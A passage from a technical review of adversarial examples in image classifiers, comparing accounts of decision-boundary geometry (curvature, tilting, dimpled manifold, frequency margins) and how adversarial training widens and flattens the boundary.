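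The symmetry supports the view that universal perturbations can work through curvature. Jetley and colleagues think the symmetry arises because objects of the same class often appear with opposite contrast in natural images, such as a black bird and a white bird against the same sky. Networks trained on MNIST, where the digits are always white on black, do not always show this symmetry.

Such scores can produce shared curvature and related normals together. Suppose, for example, that a network measures only the amounts a and b of two patterns and labels an image "frog" when a² + b² exceeds 1. The boundary is a circle in a and b, and flat in every other direction. For an image with a = 0.8 and b = 0, the nearest boundary point is at a = 1 and b = 0, where the normal points along the first pattern and the boundary curves along the second. For an image with a = 0 and b = 0.8, the normal points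 along the second pattern and the boundary curves along the first. One image's normal is therefore the other's curved direction, which would explain why DeepFool perturbations lie largely in the curved subspace that Fawzi and colleagues found. Adding or subtracting two units of the first pattern changes the label of both images to "frog".

To test how much the network depends on the curved directions, Jetley and colleagues projected every image onto the space spanned by a fixed number of directions per label and measured the accuracy. As they kept more directions, accuracy rose much sooner with the most curved ones than with the flattest, whether the curvature was positive or negative. In many cases, relatively few curved directions were enough to determine most of the labels.

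The leading singular vectors of a stack of DeepFool perturbations, a matrix close to N, showed the same trend. The directions that many normals share therefore also contribute much of the network's accuracy. DeepFool needed longer perturbations when confined to directions that contribute little to accuracy.

If useful and vulnerable directions coincide, discarding some of them to gain robustness should reduce accuracy. Jetley and colleagues tested this on AlexNet, an early convolutional network, with 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They shrank each photograph and enlarged it again, which removes fine detail. They did the same with DeepFool perturbations made for the unmodified network, then lengthened them by up to ten times.

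| Width in pixels after shrinking | Accuracy | Fooling rate, original length | Three times as long | Ten times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (unchanged) | 57.75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 55.80% | 32.75% | 88.95% | 97.65% |
| 150 | 53.50% | 35.55% | 77.90% | 95.65% |
| 120 | 51.75% | 36.15% | 66.20% | 92.90% |
| 100 | 48.10% | 41.65% | 59.95% | 88.30% |

Longer perturbations undo most of the protection that shrinking the images seems to give the network. Even at ten times the original length, the perturbation for a 100-pixel image is only about 1.5% as long as the image. Jetley and colleagues count every departure from the original photograph's label, so the fooling rates also include changes caused by blurring alone. This probably explains why the rate at the original perturbation length rises from 33% to 42% as the images get smaller.

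The overlap between useful and vulnerable directions explains why the boundary's normals near different images are related, but not why the margins are short. Even a linear classifier whose boundary is far from every image relies on few directions. For the boundary to be close, either the classes must differ by only small pixel changes along the useful directions, or training must produce a boundary closer to the images than the data require.

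### Margins along separate frequencies

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, tested whether a network places its boundary only where the training data carry class information. They first used artificial points with 100 coordinates. The position along one direction, u, depended only on the label, and the other 99 directions contained random noise. A network with ten hidden layers learned to classify every test point correctly. They then used DeepFool, restricted to particular subspaces, to measure the distance to the boundary from 1,000 points.

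| Where the search could move | Median distance |
|---|---|
| Along u only | 2.5 |
| In all 99 directions perpendicular to u | 12.4 |
| In a random three-dimensional subspace | 27.9 |
| In a random three-dimensional subspace perpendicular to u | 102.0 |

The boundary is by far closest along u. A simple boundary could produce the other distances, and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that a linear classifier would give similar ones. A flat boundary whose normal is about 11 degrees from u would be five times as far away in the perpendicular directions as along u, which matches the first two rows.

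Nobody knows in advance which directions carry class information in photographs. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues therefore used the discrete cosine transform, which represents an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies correspond to gradual changes across the picture, and high frequencies to fine detail. They measured the margin separately within blocks of neighbouring frequencies. For MNIST and ImageNet, the margin was small at low frequencies and large at high ones. For CIFAR-10, it varied less across frequencies.

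To check whether this pattern comes from the architecture or the data, the researchers swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks of the same design on the swapped images. For MNIST and ImageNet, the small margins moved to the high frequencies, although the new pattern was not an exact mirror image of the old one. Since the architecture was the same, the position of the small margins depends strongly on the data.

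A further test removed the higher frequencies from CIFAR-10 images, keeping a 16 × 16 block of the 32 × 32 wave patterns. A network trained on these smoothed images had large margins along the missing frequencies. A network already trained on the original images also developed large margins there after a few more rounds of training on smoothed ones. The network trained only on smoothed images lost just three percentage points of accuracy on the original test set, whereas the ordinary network classified only 27.45% of the smoothed images correctly. The ordinary network's labels therefore depend on fine detail that another network barely needs.

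Smoothing removes all variation at the higher frequencies, not only the part related to the labels. So the experiment can't show whether a network ignores directions because they carry no class information or because its training images never differ along them. The artificial data are better evidence on this point, since they varied along the 99 noise directions, which carried no class information.

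A second artificial dataset shows that networks do not always place a boundary across a direction that separates the classes. The two classes lie at ε and −ε along one direction, so a flat boundary between them would be at most ε from every point. Along another direction, the classes alternate every ten units, so a boundary that separates them there could be five units from every point. Either direction is enough to classify every point, but when ε was below 0.2, the networks separated the classes along the second direction and hardly responded to the first.

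When ε was above 0.5, the networks switched to the flat boundary. At ε = 0.6, this boundary is at most 0.6 from the data, even though one at a distance of five was available and both classified all test points correctly. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that training tends to put points with the same label into one region, connected by straight paths if possible. If so, the boundary lies close to the data because training tends to produce a simple arrangement rather than a wide margin. The evidence comes from a small artificial problem, but it offers a reason for short margins, which Jetley and colleagues' account does not.

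### Universal perturbations as features

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, propose that a universal perturbation contains features of its own, strong enough to dominate those of the image. They gave VGG-19 an image, a perturbation and the sum of the two separately, and compared the resulting lists of 1,000 scores by Pearson correlation, which is 1 for a perfect positive linear relation and 0 for no linear relation.

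To check that this measure is informative, they added together the two photographs in each of 1,000 pairs from ImageNet. In 445 pairs, the sum had the same label as one of the two photographs. In 96% of these, that photograph's scores correlated more strongly with the sum's scores than the other photograph's did.

They then used a universal perturbation that steers images towards the label "sea lion". The scores of the altered image correlated more strongly with those of the perturbation than with those of the original image, for which the correlation was close to zero. When they instead added random noise with a standard deviation of a tenth of the pixel range, the correlation with the original was 0.91. A universal perturbation without a target label showed the same pattern as the "sea lion" one, but less strongly.

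If the image acts as little more than background noise, almost any images should work for building a universal perturbation. Zhang, Benz and colleagues used unrelated images and reported results comparable to those of methods that need the original training data.

By contrast, when a classifier is given just a perturbation made for a single image, its scores are only weakly related to its scores for the altered image. The original image still accounts for most of the altered image's scores, even though the label has changed. This seems to conflict with the finding that DeepFool perturbations lie largely along class-separating directions.

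The two-pattern example shows that both can be true. For the image with a = 0.8, adding 0.2 of the first pattern raises a² from 0.64 to 1, which reaches the boundary. Without the image, the same 0.2 gives only a² = 0.04, so the network hardly responds. A universal perturbation of two units gives a² = 4 even without an image. A small perturbation can therefore act along a class-separating direction without looking like a feature when tested alone.

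The correlations cover all 1,000 scores, but the decision boundary depends only on the highest two. The correlations are therefore evidence of what a perturbation contributes to the network's output as a whole, but they don't give the direction of any normal. This makes the feature account a stronger explanation of universal perturbations than of the normals at individual images.

### Patterns that the layers amplify

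*Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2017) introduced the method that Kuvshinova and colleagues later applied to transformers. The method uses only the Jacobian J of a hidden layer, without labels or decision boundaries. Khrulkov and Oseledets limited their perturbations to an l-infinity norm of 10.

The combined Jacobian J for 64 images would take up about 30 terabytes, so the paper uses the power method, which doesn't require writing J out. The method multiplies a starting vector by J, multiplies the result by the transpose of J, rescales it and repeats. In the l2 version, if J stretches one direction by 3 and another by 1, each round multiplies the first component by 9 and leaves the second unchanged before rescaling. After three rounds, the first component has grown by a factor of 729 relative to the second.

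The best perturbations computed from 64 images fooled VGG-19 on 60% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, VGG-16 on 52% and ResNet-50 on 44%. For VGG-19, perturbations computed from just 16 images reached 56%. In the same comparison, the 2016 algorithm reached only about 20% with 128 images. Sixteen images can be enough only if the layer amplifies similar directions for most other images too.

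Amplification can also make the boundary's normals similar. By the chain rule, the gradient of the score difference F with respect to the pixels is Jᵀg, where J is the Jacobian of the hidden layer's outputs with respect to the pixels and g is the gradient of F with respect to those outputs. Suppose J stretches one of 100 directions tenfold and leaves the others unchanged, and g points in a random direction. The stretched direction then accounts for about a third of a normal's squared length on average, compared with 1% without the stretching. If J is similar at every image, all the normals lean towards this direction or its opposite, even if the later layers treat each image differently.

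Amplification alone does not predict the fooling rate. In VGG-19, a perturbation with a singular value of 785 fooled the network on 60% of the images, while one from a later layer with a singular value of 3,064 fooled it on 52%. Another, with a singular value of 1,275, fooled it on only 33%. Layers differ in scale, so a large change in one may affect the final scores less than a small change in another.

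Khrulkov and Oseledets see a rough correspondence between singular values and fooling rates across networks, and describe VGG-19's singular values as generally larger than VGG-16's. But VGG-16 has the larger value in all four layers for which they list both, even though its best fooling rate is lower.

The perturbation for VGG-19 also fooled VGG-16 (on 60% of images) and ResNet-50 (on 47%) more often than the other two perturbations did, including the ones built for those networks. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that different networks all learn to detect edges, so a pattern full of edges disturbs them all. This explains why the perturbations transfer, but not why networks become so sensitive to these patterns. The small margins moved when Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the frequencies, so amplification is probably not a separate cause and may be how the layers respond to whatever separates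 the classes.

### A boundary tilted towards the data

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, start from the position of the boundary relative to the data. If two groups of points lie on a horizontal line, one at −1 and the other at +1, a vertical boundary through 0 separates them at a distance of 1 from each. If the boundary is turned about 0 until it is almost horizontal, it still separates the groups, because all the points lie on the horizontal line, but it passes just over one group and just under the other. After a turn of 84 degrees, its distance from each group is only about 0.1.

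In this picture, the horizontal line stands for the data manifold and the vertical axis for a direction in which images do not vary. Tanay and Griffin measure the tilt by the deviation angle, the angle between the classifier's normal and the line through the average images of the two classes. When the angle is zero, a perturbation moves an image straight towards the other class. When it is near 90 degrees, a tiny perturbation that does not resemble the other class is enough to change the classifier's decision.

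Real images vary at least slightly in every direction, so tilting has a cost. For normally distributed data and a boundary through their centre, Tanay and Griffin give a formula for the share of points that change label when the tilt increases from θ₁ to θ₂:

(1/π) · [arctan(s · tan θ₂) − arctan(s · tan θ₁)]

Here s is the ratio of the vertical standard deviation to the horizontal one. With s = 0.001, increasing the tilt from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the labels. By the same formula, increasing the tilt from zero until typical distances fall to a hundredth of their original value changes about 3% of the labels. A linear classifier's boundary can therefore lie very close to the data with little loss of accuracy.

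A large number of pixels is not enough to bring the boundary close to the data. Tanay and Griffin enlarged MNIST's threes and sevens from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. The perturbations needed to fool the two classifiers were equally visible. They also made images whose left half is noise and whose right half is black or white, depending on the class. A linear classifier learned to use only the right half, so moving an image to the boundary turned that half grey, which a person would also place halfway between the classes.

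In their experiments with support vector machines, a type of linear classifier, the tilt depended on regularisation, a penalty on large weights during training. With too little regularisation, the classifier tilted along directions of low variance to fit chance patterns in the training set. Strong adversarial examples would then result from overfitting.

Jetley and colleagues' projections are evidence against overfitting as the cause in deep networks. The most curved directions gave almost the same accuracy on training and test images, and a gap appeared only over less vulnerable directions. The results by frequency also fit poorly with tilting. Natural images vary little at high frequencies, so a tilted boundary should be closest there, but on ImageNet the boundary is closest at low frequencies. Tilting is still possible, because a block of low frequencies may contain combinations of patterns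 that hardly vary.

The boundaries of networks trained on smoothed CIFAR-10 images could have tilted along the missing frequencies without reducing training accuracy, but they lay far from the data in those directions. So a boundary does not necessarily tilt along a direction just because doing so would leave training accuracy unchanged. This could still fit Tanay and Griffin's account if training included enough regularisation to remove the tilt.

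### The dimpled manifold

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose that the boundary follows the whole image manifold instead of being flat and tilted. In their account, training first moves the boundary close to the manifold, then bends it into shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side.

In a toy experiment, the training points form a chessboard of two classes on a horizontal plane in the middle of a cube. The trained network's boundary was almost horizontal and passed just below one class and just above the other, even though vertical walls between the chessboard's squares would have separated the classes with a wide margin. Shamir and colleagues explain that each misclassified point pulls the boundary towards itself, mostly at right angles to the board. The network can then fit the labels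 with shallow dimples instead of sharp walls by making its scores change steeply in that direction.

They tracked the average distance from CIFAR-10 test images to the decision boundary of a real network, a ResNet-50. The distance fell quickly during the first few passes through the training data and then fluctuated without falling further. This fits the two phases, but it is not evidence for the dimpled model in particular, because the distance would also fall if the network became more sensitive to class-separating directions as it learned them.

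### Perturbations on and off the manifold

Shamir and colleagues estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it from them. Near each test image, they approximated the estimated manifold by its tangent space and split adversarial perturbations into a part within that space and a part perpendicular to it. In the examples they present, the perpendicular part alone was almost enough to change the label. The part within the tangent space barely changed the scores but was visibly meaningful. In one case, it began to open the loops of an 8 to make a 2.

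They also ran attacks that could move only along the manifold or only off it. Compared with an unrestricted attack, the off-manifold attacks needed only slightly longer perturbations, while the on-manifold attacks needed significantly longer ones.

A long on-manifold distance is evidence that the boundary runs parallel to the manifold only if it exceeds the distance expected in a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. The manifold has far fewer dimensions than pixel space. Shamir and colleagues say that a typical autoencoder uses 10 to 100 times fewer dimensions than there are pixel values. For a flat boundary, the √(d/m) rule already predicts a distance of 3 to 10 margins in a random subspace of that size. In the directions perpendicular to that subspace, the distance would be at most about 5% longer than the margin. An on-manifold distance of five margins would therefore be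 no evidence that the boundary runs parallel to the manifold.

The curvature measurements by Fawzi and colleagues raise a further difficulty for the dimple explanation. In a dimple, the boundary forms a dome that comes back down towards the manifold on all sides of the image, so directly above the image it should have positive curvature along the manifold. But the average curvature near most images was negative. The strongly curved directions also contained little of the difference between two images, and no more of the change made by slightly shifting an image than expected by chance. This evidence is indirect, because the line between two distant images need not run along the manifold.

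The decision boundary must also cross the manifold, because the manifold contains images of every class. Shamir and colleagues report that Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) confirmed that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold, but argued that those on the manifold are generalisation errors. If a perturbation along the manifold changes the classifier's label, the result is another plausible image that the classifier gets wrong, just as it gets some test images wrong. Better generalisation should make these errors rarer without necessarily moving the boundary farther from the data in directions perpendicular to the manifold.

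*Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) argues that the off-manifold parts of a perturbation reflect quirks of the network it was built on, and so transfer poorly to others. Its attack suppresses these parts with simple steps such as resizing the image or using fewer brightness levels. If the argument is right, the directions that different networks share lie closer to the manifold than they would under the dimpled model. But resizing removes high frequencies, which are not the same as off-manifold directions.

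*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) aims to connect robustness with the dimension of a "perceptual manifold", the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with a probability above 0.9. The set includes inputs that look nothing like the class. Shamir and colleagues similarly describe vast regions above and below the image manifold that a network labels "cat" although they contain no recognizable cats. Because a network's probabilities change continuously with the pixels, a nonempty perceptual manifold strictly has as many dimensions as pixel space, so the paper has to use measures of effective dimension.

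### A dispute about the training labels

The class-feature and dimpled-manifold accounts give competing explanations of an experiment that Ilyas and colleagues published in 2019. In a simplified version described by Shamir and colleagues, a first network learns to distinguish cats from guacamole. The researchers then alter every image slightly so that this network labels the cats "guacamole" and the guacamole "cat". A second network learns only from the altered images and their new labels, which look wrong to a person. It still classifies many unaltered test images correctly.

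Ilyas and colleagues explain this with non-robust features, patterns that help prediction but that small perturbations can change. The altered cat images contain the non-robust features of guacamole, and learning these features helps a classifier recognize real guacamole. This agrees with the finding that vulnerable directions carry real class information.

Shamir and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. Suppose the first network's boundary passes ε below the cat images and ε above the guacamole images. The attack moves the cats down and the guacamole up, each by 2ε. The second network's boundary follows these displaced images and then forms dimples of depth ε to fit their new labels. The boundary ends up ε below the original cats and ε above the original guacamole, almost where the first boundary was.

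They think the two explanations may be compatible and associate non-robust features with off-manifold directions. The geometric explanation uses no class information in the perturbations, only the side each image moved to. But that side depends on the first network's labels, so a consistent displacement is itself a pattern that predicts the class. The experiment therefore does not decide between the two explanations.

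### High dimension as an explanation

In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) object that neither tilting nor the dimpled manifold rigorously explains why networks tolerate random noise much larger than an adversarial perturbation. They prove that for a point near a flat boundary, the chance that random noise pushes it across falls exponentially with the number of dimensions. For a linear classifier with two labels, they also prove under mild conditions that a perturbation that causes one point to be misclassified will probably do the same to others of its class.

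They object more to the lack of proof than to a conflict with tilting. A tilted boundary is flat, so the result for flat boundaries applies to it. Tanay and Griffin make the same point informally.

Sutton and colleagues trained networks to distinguish pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. In a typical pair, 90% of the test images were susceptible to an attack. They tried 2,000 random perturbations on each susceptible image. For 2.6% of these images, at least one perturbation changed the label when the perturbations were up to five times as long as the adversarial one. This rose to 41% when they were up to ten times as long.

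The second figure is much higher than a flat boundary would give. In 3,072 dimensions, at least one of 2,000 random vectors ten times as long as the margin should reach a flat boundary for only about three images in 100,000. Part of the gap may arise because the attack overestimated the margin. If the true margin is 0.63 times the length the attack found, the same calculation gives about 41%. Curvature of the boundary could also contribute.

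High dimension explains why random noise rarely crosses a nearby boundary, but not why the boundary is nearby, or why networks with more than two labels have boundaries with similar orientations near images of different classes.

### Which observations each account predicts

The table shows which observations about naturally trained networks each of the four main accounts predicts. "No" means that the account does not predict the observation without a further assumption, not that the two contradict each other.

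| Observation | Class-separating directions | Amplification | Tilting | Dimpled manifold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The boundary is close to nearly every image | Only if the class information is faint or training ignores wider margins | Yes, if the amplification is strong | Yes | Yes |
| It is close along fifty perpendicular directions from one image | Possible, if the boundary curves | Possible, if many directions are amplified | No | No |
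| Normals near different images share a subspace | Yes | Yes, if the Jacobians are similar | Yes | Only if the manifold is nearly flat |
| One perturbation, with one sign, fools most images | Yes | Not by itself | No | No |
| Perturbations transfer between networks | Yes, if the networks learn the same features | Yes, if the networks learn similar filters | Only if they tilt alike | Left open |
| On ImageNet, margins are larger at high frequencies | Yes, if class information lies at low frequencies | Not by itself | No | No |

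Neither manifold account easily explains the fifty directions that Paiton and colleagues found. A flat, tilted boundary between two labels has only one normal, and in the dimpled model the shortest path from an image to a sheet runs in only one direction. Shamir and colleagues expect the boundaries between different pairs of labels to have roughly perpendicular normals, but with ten labels this gives an image only nine directions.

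The same two accounts have trouble explaining the sign of universal perturbations, because a fixed perturbation can push only one of two classes across the boundary between them. An account based on class-separating directions avoids this problem and also explains the dominant labels that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noticed.

The dimpled model explains short margins more easily than it explains why the boundary's normals share a subspace. The directions perpendicular to a curved manifold change from place to place, and in pixel space each image has thousands of them. Nothing in the model makes the normals point in the same few directions everywhere. Shamir and colleagues name the transfer of adversarial examples between networks as their main open problem and hope that the common shape of the image manifold will help explain it.

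The manifold accounts better explain why the boundary is close and why minimal perturbations look like noise. Jetley and colleagues explain which directions a network is sensitive to, but their account needs something like the preference for simple boundaries in Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' artificial data to explain the short margins. None of the four accounts predicts that the average curvature near images is negative.

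## How does adversarial training change the distance and shape of the boundary?

Researchers have to measure the boundary's shape and its exact distance from an image, because adversarial training does not directly set either. In experiments on several networks, the training moved the boundary away from most images and made it flatter. Small perturbations in many perpendicular directions can still reach it.

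### Margins during training

Mickisch and colleagues tracked the decision boundary during training. After every epoch, or pass through the training data, they used DeepFool to estimate the margins of 1,000 randomly chosen images. Under natural training on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grey pictures of clothing, the average margin started very short, jumped during the first epoch and then declined. It was still falling in late epochs, when the error rates barely changed.

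Short margins are expected before training because the network's parameters are random. If a flat boundary passes through the all-black image with a random orientation, its distance from any other image is typically only 1/√d of that image's length, or 1/28 for pictures of 28 × 28 pixels. Random parameters don't explain the decline after the first epoch.

Mickisch and colleagues consider two explanations for the shrinking margins, overfitting and limited network capacity, and doubt both. Overfitting should raise test error as the margins shrink, but test error was falling during much of the decline, and test images had about the same margins as training images. If the networks were too small to combine accuracy with wide margins, adversarial training should not help, but the same architectures kept much wider margins under it. The argument against limited capacity is complete only if the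 adversarially trained networks are equally accurate, since otherwise they may have traded accuracy for margin.

Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, argue that there is a trade-off between the minimum and average margins. They report that training to high accuracy raises the minimum margin but lowers the average. For example, suppose training changes the margins of four images from 3, 3, 3 and −1 to 1, 1, 1 and 0.5, where a negative margin means the image is misclassified. The only error is corrected and the minimum rises, but the average falls from 2 to 0.875.

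Mickisch and colleagues similarly found that misclassified images were much closer to the boundary than correctly labelled ones, and that the boundary moved closer to them as training went on. They suggest that the loss pulls the boundary towards each misclassified image. Once the boundary has passed an image, the network labels it correctly, but with a tiny margin.

In these experiments, adversarial training replaced half of the images in each training step with versions that projected gradient descent had altered under an l-infinity limit. On Fashion-MNIST, the average margin stayed fairly high, and its slight decline began later than under natural training. On MNIST, it rose slightly, and the average l2 margin was nearly twice that of the naturally trained network. Training against l-infinity changes therefore increased l2 margins too. However, the boundary kept moving towards wrongly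 labelled images even under adversarial training.

The paper reports adversarial training only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Its abstract also mentions CIFAR-10, but the paper leaves those results to a later version. In Shamir and colleagues' naturally trained CIFAR-10 network, the decline stopped after the first few epochs.

### Distances in an adversarially trained ResNet-50

Paiton and colleagues made the most detailed comparison on CIFAR-10. They ran their search for fifty perpendicular directions on versions of both their architectures that were adversarially trained with changes of l2 norm up to 0.5. The table shows how often the adversarially trained ResNet-50 is still correct after an image moves a given distance along one of the directions found for it. This network's accuracy on unaltered test images is 90.83%, compared with 95.25% for the naturally trained version.

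| Step length | 1st direction | 2nd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86.29% | 90.83% | 90.83% | 90.83% |
| 0.25 | 79.93% | 89.01% | 90.83% | 90.83% |
| 0.5 | 65.40% | 84.47% | 87.20% | 87.20% |
| 1 | 36.33% | 54.50% | 65.40% | 73.57% |
| 2 | 2.72% | 5.45% | 13.62% | 17.26% |

If these percentages are defined like those for the naturally trained network, 65.4% means that 72 of the 100 test images keep their label after a step of 0.5 along the first direction. The same step changes all 100 labels in the naturally trained network. Interpolating between the rows gives a typical margin of about 0.85, compared with about 0.11 after natural training.

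Adversarial training increases the distance to the boundary, according to both the table and the main text of the paper. The abstract could mislead on this point because it describes quantifying how much "boundary distances and curvatures reduce" after adversarial training, which sounds as if the boundary moved closer.

For 28 of the 100 images, a step of 0.5 along the first direction changes the label, even though the networks were trained to resist changes of up to that length. The proportion among all test images is probably higher, because the researchers used only images the networks classified correctly, and Mickisch and colleagues found that misclassified images lie closer to the boundary.

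The adversarially trained network can also still be attacked in many directions. The search found fifty for every image, as it had for the naturally trained network, and a step of 2 along the tenth direction changes 81 of the 100 labels. For at least 21 images, the first perturbation is longer than 1 and the tenth is no longer than 2. If the first is close to the true margin, a single flat boundary could be reached within a distance of 2 along at most four perpendicular directions, since (2/1)² = 4. In that case, several boundaries or a curved one must lie around these images.

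The adversarially trained network's perturbations become visible at about the twentieth direction, while the naturally trained network's are still hard to see at the fiftieth. Their content also differs. For example, when the adversarially trained network misclassifies a ship as a car, the perturbation has added shapes that look like wheels. A perturbation's length is a poor guide to how much a person sees the picture change. One ship could pass for a car at first glance after a perturbation of length 1.12, while a horse perturbed by 1.2 was still clearly a horse.

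Adversarial training moved the boundary farther from the data in the larger WideResNet-70-16 than in the ResNet-50, but the difference between the two architectures was much smaller than the difference between natural and adversarial training.

### Variation between the directions

Paiton and colleagues also measured the distance to the boundary in directions between the ones they had found. For each subspace, they divided the largest distance along any sampled direction by the largest distance along the directions that define the subspace. A ratio of 2 means that the boundary is twice as far away somewhere in between as the largest distance along the defining directions. The ratios were consistently smaller for the adversarially trained network, so the distance to its boundary varies less within the subspace.

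The researchers again left out boundary points with impossible pixel values. The points they kept cover at least 60% of the sampled directions for the adversarially trained network and at least 40% for the naturally trained one. If most of the missing points are distant, leaving them out lowers the naturally trained network's ratios more, so the real difference may be larger than reported.

However, adversarial training does not reduce the variation in distance from one found direction to the next. By the same interpolation, the typical tenth perturbation is about 1.6 times as long as the typical first one after natural training and about 1.8 times as long after adversarial training. Adversarial training seems to have increased the distances along these ten directions by similar factors.

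### Which labels are nearby

The fifty directions around an image can all lead to the same wrong label or to several. Paiton and colleagues measured this variety with entropy, which is zero if all the directions lead to the same label and highest if they are spread evenly over the nine wrong labels. In the ResNet-50, adversarial training raised the entropy for all ten classes except birds and ships.

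They conclude that after adversarial training, the closeness of a class's boundary to an image is a weaker sign that the class is similar in meaning. In a naturally trained network, for example, the regions around a cat image might be mostly "dog", while in an adversarially trained one they might have a wider mix of labels.

The evidence for this is weak, partly because each class had only ten images. In the WideResNet, the entropy rose for only six of the ten classes, and for airplanes it rose only from 1.83 to 1.84. If training had no effect and each class were equally likely to go up or down, six or more would go up 38% of the time. For cats, the entropy rose from 1.56 to 1.97 in the ResNet-50 but fell from 1.53 to 1.41 in the WideResNet. The average increase over all classes was 0.18 in the ResNet-50 and 0.07 in the WideResNet.

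### A flatter boundary

Paiton and colleagues repeated their curvature measurements on the adversarially trained ResNet-50. Its boundary was flatter, both at the points its perturbations reached and at points between two test images. The change was larger near the images, and larger within the subspaces the search had found than within random ones, where both networks' boundaries are fairly flat. Their smaller check on the WideResNet gave similar results.

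Some of this flattening may reflect the greater distance. If we enlarged the boundary around an image sevenfold, every margin would be seven times as long and every curvature a seventh as large. Curvature multiplied by margin would stay the same, so the boundary would bend just as much relative to the margin. Paiton and colleagues do not report this product, which would show whether the boundary was straightened or only enlarged.

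The greater distance also lowers the maximum possible positive curvature at the nearest boundary point, from about 9 for a margin of 0.11 to about 1.2 for a margin of 0.85. The mean curvature near images was more negative for the naturally trained network. This limit does not apply to negative curvature, so the larger margins alone did not make that difference inevitable.

### The curvature of the loss

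In an earlier study, *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) measured the curvature of a different function, the training loss as a function of an image's pixels. They continued training naturally trained ResNet-18 networks on adversarial examples made with DeepFool, for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Starting from trained networks let them isolate the effect of the adversarial examples.

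The eigenvalues of the loss's Hessian measure how strongly the loss curves along each eigenvector. In measurements at 100 test images, a few eigenvalues were large and the rest were small before adversarial training. Adversarial training shrank the large ones dramatically, so the loss near an image became much closer to linear.

The loss can be curved even where the decision boundary is flat. For a linear classifier with two labels and a score difference F, the usual loss for an image of the first class is log(1 + e^(−F)). This loss curves along the weight vector, although the boundary F = 0 is flat. Multiplying all the scores by a constant also changes the curvature of the loss without moving the boundary.

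The curvature of the loss and the curvature of the boundary are related, though. With two labels, the boundary is the set of points where this loss equals log 2. Its curvature at any point depends on how much the loss bends in directions tangent to the boundary, divided by how steep the loss is there. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the Hessian at the image, not at the boundary, and it includes bending along the gradient, which does not curve the boundary.

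One of their measurements suggests that the scores themselves may have become more linear. On CIFAR-10, the cosine between the loss's gradient and the direction in which the loss curves most rose from 0.43 to 0.90. It would be exactly 1 in a linear classifier with two labels, because the loss there curves only along the gradient. They also show cross-sections of the boundary that look flatter after the extra training, but they don't report its curvature, so the measurements by Paiton and colleagues are better evidence that the boundary flattens.

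### Why a bending loss shortens the margin

Suppose a two-label network classifies an image correctly, and the loss has to rise by c before the label changes. Let g be the length of the loss's gradient at the image and ν the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian. If the loss is quadratic near the image, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues prove that the margin is at least

(g/ν) · [√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1].

With g = 1 and c = 1, this lower bound is close to 1 when ν is close to zero, 0.5 when ν = 4 and 0.33 when ν = 12. If the loss curves upwards in the direction an attacker moves, it rises faster along the way, so the attacker needs a shorter step.

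The theorem also gives an upper bound, which replaces g with the gradient's component along the most curved direction. For ν = 4, the margin is between 0.50 and 0.61 if the cosine between the gradient and that direction is 0.43, and between 0.50 and 0.52 if it is 0.90. The theorem compares losses with the same g and c, but adversarial training can change g, c and ν, so we can't use the theorem to determine how much of a longer margin comes from lower curvature.

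A nearly linear loss is also easier to search. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 network before and after the extra training, with an l-infinity limit of 4 on the 255 scale. The table gives the network's accuracy under attack.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| Projected gradient descent, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

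After adversarial training, a one-step attack is almost as effective as a twenty-step attack. DeepFool missed many label changes that the strongest attack found in the original network, but very few in the adversarially trained one. It therefore probably overestimates margins more in the original network. If so, Mickisch and colleagues' comparison understates how much adversarial training increases margins.

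### Penalising curvature directly

Low curvature could be a cause of robustness or a side effect of whatever produces it. To find out, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks to have low loss curvature without showing them adversarial examples. They added a penalty to the loss:

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

Here ℓ is the loss, h is a small step, and z is the vector of the gradient's signs, scaled to length 1. If the loss were linear, the two gradients would be equal and the penalty would be zero. The penalty covers only the direction z because the loss tends to curve strongly along the gradient, and checking every direction would be slow.

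They continued training two naturally trained networks with this penalty for 20 epochs, then attacked them with 20 steps of projected gradient descent under an l-infinity limit of 8. The table compares their CIFAR-10 results with those of networks trained adversarially from the start.

| Network and training | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, natural | 94.9% | 0.0% |
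| ResNet-18, curvature penalty | 81.2% | 36.3% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet-28×10, natural | 94.6% | 0.0% |
| WideResNet-28×10, curvature penalty | 83.1% | 41.4% |
| WideResNet-28×10, adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |

Under attack, a ResNet trained with the penalty reaches 83% of the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet, and a WideResNet reaches 90% of its adversarially trained counterpart's. On SVHN, with a limit of 12, accuracy under attack was 28.4% with the penalty and 33% with adversarial training.

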